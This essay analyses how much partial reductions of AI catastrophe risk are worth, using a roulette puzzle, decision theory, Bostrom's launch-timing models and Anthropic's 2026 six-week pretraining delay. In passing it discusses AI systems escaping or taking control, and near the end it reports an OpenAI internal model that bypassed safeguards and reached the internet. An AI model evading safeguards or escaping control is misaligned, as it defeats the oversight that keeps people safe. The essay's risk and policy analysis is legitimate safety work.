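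So in the futures where a partial reduction makes a difference, it eliminates the risk completely. The remaining 9 percent is a reason to look for further measures, but it doesn't make the measure that removed the other percentage point any less valuable.

The size of the residual risk can mislead people about which measures matter most. In the earlier example of seven measures that each remove 30 percent of the remaining risk, the first lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, to 7 percent, and the last lowers it by about 0.35 points, to 0.8 percent. Someone who judged the measures by the risk that remained would prefer the last, although the first saves more than eight times as many expected lives. A measure that removes a fixed fraction of the risk is more valuable when the starting risk is higher.

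### Paying extra for certainty

Many people still want to pay more for complete safety, and they favor it even when their own lives are not at stake. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. In one survey, respondents ranked three plans for cleaning up two hazardous waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans would prevent six cases a year. The third would prevent only five but would eliminate every case at the smaller site, and 42 percent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the better plans. That ranking is hard to defend, because the third plan would allow one more case of cancer a year than either of the others.

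Landsburg failed his own test and mostly concluded that his intuition was wrong. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey also hesitated before accepting the theory's answer. He thought that people who pay more for certainty are irrational. In his view, they understand the odds but panic when they see a chance to escape the risk entirely.

A practical argument supports Jeffrey's side. Suppose a player would pay up to $2 million to remove two bullets of two but only $1 million to remove one of four, and his captors charge $1.5 million. They use the two-stage version, with an even chance of execution before the three-chamber revolver, and the player pays only if he survives the first stage. He refuses if they ask him at the start but agrees if they ask him after he has escaped execution. Nothing about the revolver has changed, and he knew from the start that his answer would matter only if he escaped.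 He might even pay a fee at the start to stop himself from agreeing later. A government would make a similar mistake if it refused to prepare for a preventable danger because an unpreventable one might strike first.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, defend a more permissive view. They reject Linearity, the rule that a gamble is worth exactly the expected value of its prizes. Under that rule, a given change in risk has the same value whatever the starting level.

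They prove that Linearity follows from two other principles. They accept the first, which is that people should match their beliefs to the chances they know, so that someone who knows a coin is fair is 50 percent confident of heads. The second, which they call Chance Neutrality, is that once you know what happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. If you get home safely and then find that a wheel on your car was about to come off, Chance Neutrality implies that the danger was not bad in itself, because no accident happened.

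They reject Chance Neutrality with two examples. Ann climbs mountains partly because she finds confronting danger worthwhile, although she doesn't want to be hurt and avoids climbs that are too dangerous. Bob doesn't want his father's spare watch, but is outraged when his father decides to give it to Bob's sibling. He is content once his father tosses a coin for it, even if he loses. Both care about chances as well as results, and neither seems irrational.

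A defender of the standard theory can reply that Ann wants excitement and Bob wants fair treatment, and that these are outcomes like any other. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that Ann wouldn't value a simulated climb nearly as much, however exciting it was, and that for Bob, having a chance of the watch is part of being treated fairly. This is convincing, but it doesn't give removing the last bullet any special value, and Ann in fact prefers some risk to none. The examples show that it is permissible to care about risk itself, but they don't settle how much anyone should care at each level of risk.

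Their other argument uses a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Under Linearity, a person can be cautious about money only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose that, however rich she is, she turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin's theorem implies that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining an infinite amount. Refusing that second bet would be absurd, so people who dislike small gambles probably dislike risk for its own sake. But they dislike the chance of loss in these bets, and a cut from 10 to 9 percent reduces a chance of loss just as a cut from 1 to 0 does.

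Another way to defend the ordinary reaction is to describe survival in more detail. The calculation gives "alive" the same value whatever the player has lived through, yet someone who survives a bad car crash may feel far more relief than someone who was never in danger. If surviving a more heavily loaded revolver is a different and better outcome than surviving a lightly loaded one, the two sums no longer have to be equal, and the player can always pay more to reach a lower number of bullets without contradicting himself.

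This makes the preference consistent, but not necessarily sensible. A player who always cared most about how many bullets remained would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove four out of five. Someone with the same preference about AI would rather cut the risk from 1 percent to zero than from 50 percent to 1 percent. The larger cut would save 3.9 billion expected lives and the smaller one 80 million, a difference that no amount of relief among survivors could make up for.

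A milder, more reasonable version holds that each percentage point removed matters somewhat more as the risk gets lower, so going from 10 to 9 percent is worth less than going from 2 to 1. If so, each reduction also makes the next one more valuable, which is a reason to combine several partial measures rather than reject the first.

### When zero is not for sale

The strongest preference for certainty would add a special bonus for eliminating the risk entirely. Suppose a person values any chance of survival below 100 percent at 20 percent less than the standard theory says. Under the roulette rules, she would give up just over a fifth of everything that makes her life worth living to remove a final risk of one in a million. She would give up only about 1 percent to cut a risk from 10 to 9 percent, because some risk would remain and she would get no bonus.

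People accept small risks of death for small gains. Stefánsson discusses the axiom of Continuity, which implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Many people say they would never risk their lives for £10, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though a car might kill them on the way.

Human extinction may seem different from one person's death, and many people feel that no ordinary gain could justify any risk of it. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) argues that a decision-maker whose aim varies smoothly, such as social welfare, can't refuse every such risk and still accept sensible trade-offs in easy cases unless she gives up another plausible principle, such as transitivity. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least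 as good as C. The question remains open, since he also explores a weaker condition that would be compatible with the refusal.

However this is settled, the refusal doesn't support the view that partial measures are useless. If extinction were infinitely bad, removing one point of a 10 percent risk would be worth any finite price. Placing extra value on reaching zero risk can't help anyone choose between real policies, because none of them reaches zero. Even a perfect treaty on AI would leave other existential dangers, such as pandemics.

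### Whose money pays for the reduction

The answer depends on the puzzle's rule that a dead player loses nothing by having paid. A reader of Landsburg's post subtracted the payment in full whether he lived or died, and so concluded that he should pay twice as much to remove the two bullets. Landsburg corrected him by pointing to the rule.

A game show makes the difference easier to see. There are six boxes. Some are empty, and each of the others contains $6,000. You will open one, but first you can pay the host to put $6,000 in some of the empty ones. Assume that every dollar is worth the same to you.

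| Purchase | Most to pay from winnings | Most to pay from your own money |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the only empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fill both of two empty boxes | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Fill one of four empty boxes | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If you pay only out of your winnings, the results match the roulette puzzle. Filling one of four empty boxes raises your chance of winning from a third to a half, and half the time you won't have to pay. If you pay from your own money, you lose the payment even when you open an empty box, so filling one of four is worth only half as much as filling two of two, and the ordinary intuition about the revolver is correct. But filling one of four is still worth as much as filling the only empty box, so certainty adds no extra value under either rule.

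The strangest assumption in Landsburg's puzzle is that players don't care what happens to their money after they die. Another reader objected that rational people do care, and write wills. The objection is good when one person faces a revolver, but human extinction would leave no heirs, so the assumption would then be true. In this respect, extinction resembles payment from winnings.

A roulette player, though, has no chance to spend his money between the offer and the shot, whereas the danger from AI may be years away. People who pay for safety every year until then, as in Jones's model, could have spent the money on holidays or better schools, and they lose those things whether or not the catastrophe comes. The same is true of money spent on safety research and inspections, and of income lost to a slower economy, before the danger arrives.

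Some costs do fall only on survivors. If a government borrows to pay for safety research, later taxpayers repay the debt only if humanity survives. The cures that a pause delays are also like winnings, because AI would have delivered them only if it hadn't first caused a catastrophe. Real policies usually combine these costs with others that don't depend on survival.

The next table shows the most an American should pay to reduce the risk by one percentage point, again assuming that a life is worth $10 million and that every dollar counts equally.

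| Reduction in risk | Cost falls before the danger | Cost falls only on survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% to 9% | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 50% to 49% | $100,000 | $196,000 |
| 99% to 98% | $100,000 | $5 million |

At the 10 percent risk in the airplane comparison, the choice between the two rules changes the answer by only a tenth, much less than the uncertainty about p and about what any policy would achieve. Multiplying the risk a measure removes by the value of what people would lose therefore gives a good estimate of the measure's worth, whatever risk remains.

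The choice of rule matters much more to pessimists. Someone who shares Irving's view that extinction is a coin toss should accept nearly twice the cost for each percentage point of risk removed if only survivors will bear it. At Yampolskiy's 99 percent, removing one point doubles the chance of survival, and the acceptable cost to each survivor rises to $5 million. Most people could never pay that much, and the figure of $10 million per life comes from much smaller risks, so in practice the person should accept almost any debt. Pessimism is therefore a reason to spend more on safety, rather than to conclude that spending is pointless. A pessimist should want governments to borrow heavily for it now, while most lenders still expect to be repaid.

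## What a delay buys when the risk recurs

The player in the roulette puzzle pulls the trigger once, and the passenger decides about a single flight, but AI companies decide again with every new generation of models. A small risk per generation can become large over many generations, and a precaution that a company takes once does much less than one it takes every time.

### Ten generations at 2 percent

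Suppose that every generation of models has the same chance r of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. The chance of surviving n generations is then

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the catastrophe risk per generation, r, is 2 percent, the chance of surviving ten generations is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 percent, so the total catastrophe probability is 18.3 percent. For the total to be 10 percent, r would have to be about 1 percent.

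Halving the risk from every generation would reduce the total from 18.3 to 9.6 percent, while halving it for one generation would reduce the total only to 17.5 percent. A rule that stays in force can therefore remove about ten times as much risk as an equally strong one-time effort by a company.

The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the usual way of training AI has a hidden flaw. If it does, each generation has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, there is no danger. The risk from the first generation is still 2 percent, but the total over ten generations is only 8.9 percent. In this case, survival is also evidence that there is no flaw. After ten harmless generations, the probability that the flaw exists would have dropped from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

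A company's good safety record is much less reassuring if the danger grows with capability. If the first generation has a risk of 0.02 percent and the risk doubles each time, it reaches about 10 percent in the tenth generation. The total risk over ten generations is 19.1 percent, close to the figure for a steady 2 percent per generation, but nearly half of it comes from the tenth. Halving the tenth generation's risk would lower the total to 14.5 percent, while halving the first generation's risk would lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

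In the extreme case, nearly all the risk comes from one transition, such as the creation of the first AI system that could take control away from people. If that system were safe and could stop anyone from building a dangerous one, the later risks would disappear, and a single probability of catastrophe would describe the situation well. Recurring risk would be a better description if several developers kept building powerful systems that could each escape control.

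The rising pattern seems the most realistic of these. Today's models can't do what people fear most from superintelligence, but nobody knows which future model will be the first that can. Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although he notes that it may be a gradual process of many advances and deployments, and he expects his reasoning to apply to that case too. It does apply to how long to wait before any one step, but if the danger recurs, people may have to wait more than once.

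### How much risk a delay removes

Delaying is the closest thing in AI policy to keeping a plane at the gate while mechanics inspect it. Suppose that all the developers at the frontier, meaning those with the most advanced systems, stop making their AI more capable while safety research continues. If the catastrophe probability p falls at a relative rate of g a year, a delay of d years leaves a risk of p × exp(−gd), where exp is the exponential function. The risk removed is

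p × (1 − exp(−gd)).

Nobody has measured g. The table uses an invented value of 20 percent a year and a starting risk of 10 percent.

| Delay for the whole frontier | Risk removed (points) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.23 | 9.8% |
| One year | 1.8 | 8.2% |
| Two years | 3.3 | 6.7% |
| Five years | 6.3 | 3.7% |
| Ten years | 8.6 | 1.4% |

Each year of waiting removes less risk than the year before, because less remains. At this rate it takes about three and a half years to halve the risk and eleven and a half to bring it down to 1 percent.

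The value of g could also change during the wait. Researchers might run out of useful experiments on existing models, or they might make a discovery that solves most of the problem at once. If g were zero, a delay would only postpone the danger.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's timing models extend his surgery comparison to a patient who needs a risky operation and can wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. In the basic version, the yearly risk of dying is again m₀ = 1/40 (2.5 percent) before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch.

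The best time to launch follows from comparing what a little more waiting gains and loses. Waiting lowers the chance of dying in the launch at a rate of gp. It also exposes people to the ordinary risk of death, m₀, but this costs them the long life only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the launch would have succeeded. Finally, people get to live through the waiting time itself, a small gain worth m₁ in the same units. The gains and losses balance when

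gp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p),

so people should launch once p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(g + m₀).

The next table shows some of Bostrom's results. His rates of progress are the share of the remaining risk that disappears in a year.

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
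| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favor an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent and progress cuts it by 1 percent of its current level each year, a year's wait lowers it only to 19.8 percent while 2.5 percent of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. If progress cuts the risk by 99 percent a year, most of the danger is gone within months, and waiting longer removes little more. The longest waits make sense at rates in between, where each year still helps but reducing the risk takes many years.

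The best wait also depends on how people value their future. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, a very long life counts for less against the danger of dying soon, so they should wait longer. With an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch immediately. If, on top of that, each extra year of life matters less to them than the one before, they should wait 1.1 years.

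For a 10 percent risk and a g of 20 percent, the rule gives a launch point of 10.8 percent, so people should launch at once. With the 3 percent discount rate, they should wait about three months.

But the constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. If 2.5 percent of the world's population died every year, that would be 200 million people. About 62 million actually die, or 0.8 percent, because most people alive are decades away from old age. In the first years of a delay, fewer than a third as many people would die as the model assumes. At the real death rate, and without discounting, the launch point falls from 10.8 to about 3.4 percent. People facing a 10 percent risk should then wait several years, even though the death rate would rise as they aged. Bostrom's table therefore overstates the case for a quick launch at the risk level in the airplane comparison, even for someone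 who cares only about people alive today.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom compares the best strategy under many of his assumptions to a ship that is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

His timing results show why this could be sensible. Before the system exists, researchers can only guess which of its features will be dangerous, so safety progress may be slow and waiting may achieve little. Once they can test the real system, progress may speed up enough to justify a short wait. If safety work cut the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting 1.3 years would lower it from 20 percent to about 1 percent.

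This strategy puts the pause at the moment when stopping is hardest, because the developer has a system worth a fortune, its competitors may be only months behind, and thieves have more reason than ever to steal it. A lead of a few months is also too short for a wait of 1.3 years. The developer can't assume that testing is safe either, because a dangerous system might escape before anyone deploys it.

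If safety research goes well on today's models, some of the delay could come earlier. If it requires the real system, early delays might use up the public's patience before the important one. When to delay depends on how g changes as AI becomes more capable, and researchers know even less about that than about g's present value.

### Waiting for humanity's sake

A simpler deployment model from 2021, which Bostrom summarizes in a footnote, maximizes the chance that humanity survives rather than the lifespans of people alive today. It compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

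"Safety improvement" here means growth in the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − p. If a year of research cuts the risk from 10 to 8.2 percent, the chance of success rises from 90 to 91.8 percent, a proportional improvement of 2 percent. Ord's estimates imply a background hazard of roughly 0.07 percent a year from dangers other than AI. The improvement is nearly thirty times that hazard, so it is still worth waiting.

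If g stays at 20 percent, the two rates become equal when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.36 percent, nearly 17 years later. This wait is much longer than the one in Bostrom's basic model because an individual is quite likely to die within a few decades, but humanity is not.

The rule doesn't support waiting forever, though. If nobody removes the other dangers, one of them will eventually destroy humanity, and a launch with a small enough risk improves humanity's chances of survival.

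A government that fears for its own survival would launch sooner. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year that a nuclear war would destroy it, under the same rule it would launch after less than four years, at a risk of 4.8 percent. That would be reasonable by its own standards but about 13 years too early for everyone else. If the most frightened government chooses the launch date, even a correct rule for humanity won't determine that date.

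### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

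He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

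In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The gap between six weeks and three days exists because Anthropic delayed one stage of one model without stopping its research. During those weeks, its staff could keep looking for better training methods to use in the January run. Those methods may produce a more capable model than the November run would have, which would make up part of the lost time.

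A proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has the same problem. He suggested that companies agree not to pretrain models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but warn that unused improvements in methods would accumulate, so a company that later broke or escaped the limit could advance very quickly. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training.

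AI also speeds up the research that continues. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluation group METR, which had recently examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Existing models could keep providing that help during the delay.

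With a starting risk of 10 percent and the invented g of 20 percent, stopping the whole frontier for six weeks would remove about 0.23 percentage points of risk. Postponing dangerous capabilities by three days would remove about 0.016 points, still saving 1.3 million lives in expectation. About half a million people die in three days, so on these numbers the delay would be worthwhile even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately.

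### A wait after every model

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The law Amodei proposed would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimates the effect of both measures on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

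| Measure | Milestone | Postponed by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
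| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day rule can postpone superintelligence by more than a month because companies have to wait again with every new model. This makes it more like lowering a recurring risk each time than lowering it once. But the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

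The rule also resembles a very small version of Bostrom's pause in the harbor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so Anthropic's safety researchers can study the new system while its capabilities researchers wait. But two weeks leaves little time for study, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock find that his proposals would not achieve this. With the invented numbers, the 37-day postponement removes 0.2 points of risk and the 126-day one about 0.7 points, while two years would remove 3.3. Lifland thinks even a year or two is too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

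Olle Häggström is harsher. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that 85 would have been a better figure than 50. Even on the generous assumption that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of AI, six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks.

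He wants the car to stop. Slowing down helps if the fog is lifting, because the driver will see more of the road before reaching the edge. How much it helps depends on g. But slowing from 90 to 85 gives the fog very little extra time to lift.

### What else the delay might do

A delay by one company can slow others too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. A slowdown by all the American companies would therefore hold Chinese developers back, but a delay by Anthropic alone would have much less effect because they could still copy OpenAI and Google.

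The work done during the delay could matter more than the postponement. In the example with ten generations at 2 percent, suppose six weeks of extra work lowered one generation's risk from 2 to 1.9 percent. The total risk would fall by 0.08 percentage points, about five times the reduction from the three-day postponement. Better protection of the weights could also help, by preventing a thief from running the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Moving more than 100 people into safety and security would keep helping long after January.

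Amodei also hopes to influence other companies by example. He says that when a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, and a practice that attracts recruits is easier to copy than one that slows a company down.

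Still, even a weak precedent could reduce risk more than the delay itself. If it raised the chance of a later one-year pause across the whole frontier by one percentage point, it would remove 0.018 points of risk on average, slightly more than the three days do. Lifland likewise values the 14-day experiment partly as practice for longer waits.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports an earlier delay at OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay was new in that the company did not wait for an accident. A company would have to act this early if the first serious accident might be unrecoverable.

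Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when the delay was announced, and they rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI. If other companies concluded that a short delay does little financial harm, they might be more willing to try one. But Tech Trenches says a major stock index added Anthropic the same day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. Investors also already knew about the delay, because Anthropic's October share prospectus had mentioned one of "more than a month".

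Tech Trenches also doubts that the delay is a real sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick.

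Anthropic could answer much of this criticism without waiting for a law. Amodei says independent evaluators have already begun working inside the company. They could confirm the original schedule. Anthropic could also publish the standard that the model's security and alignment must meet before pretraining begins, which would give competitors a test to copy as well as a date.
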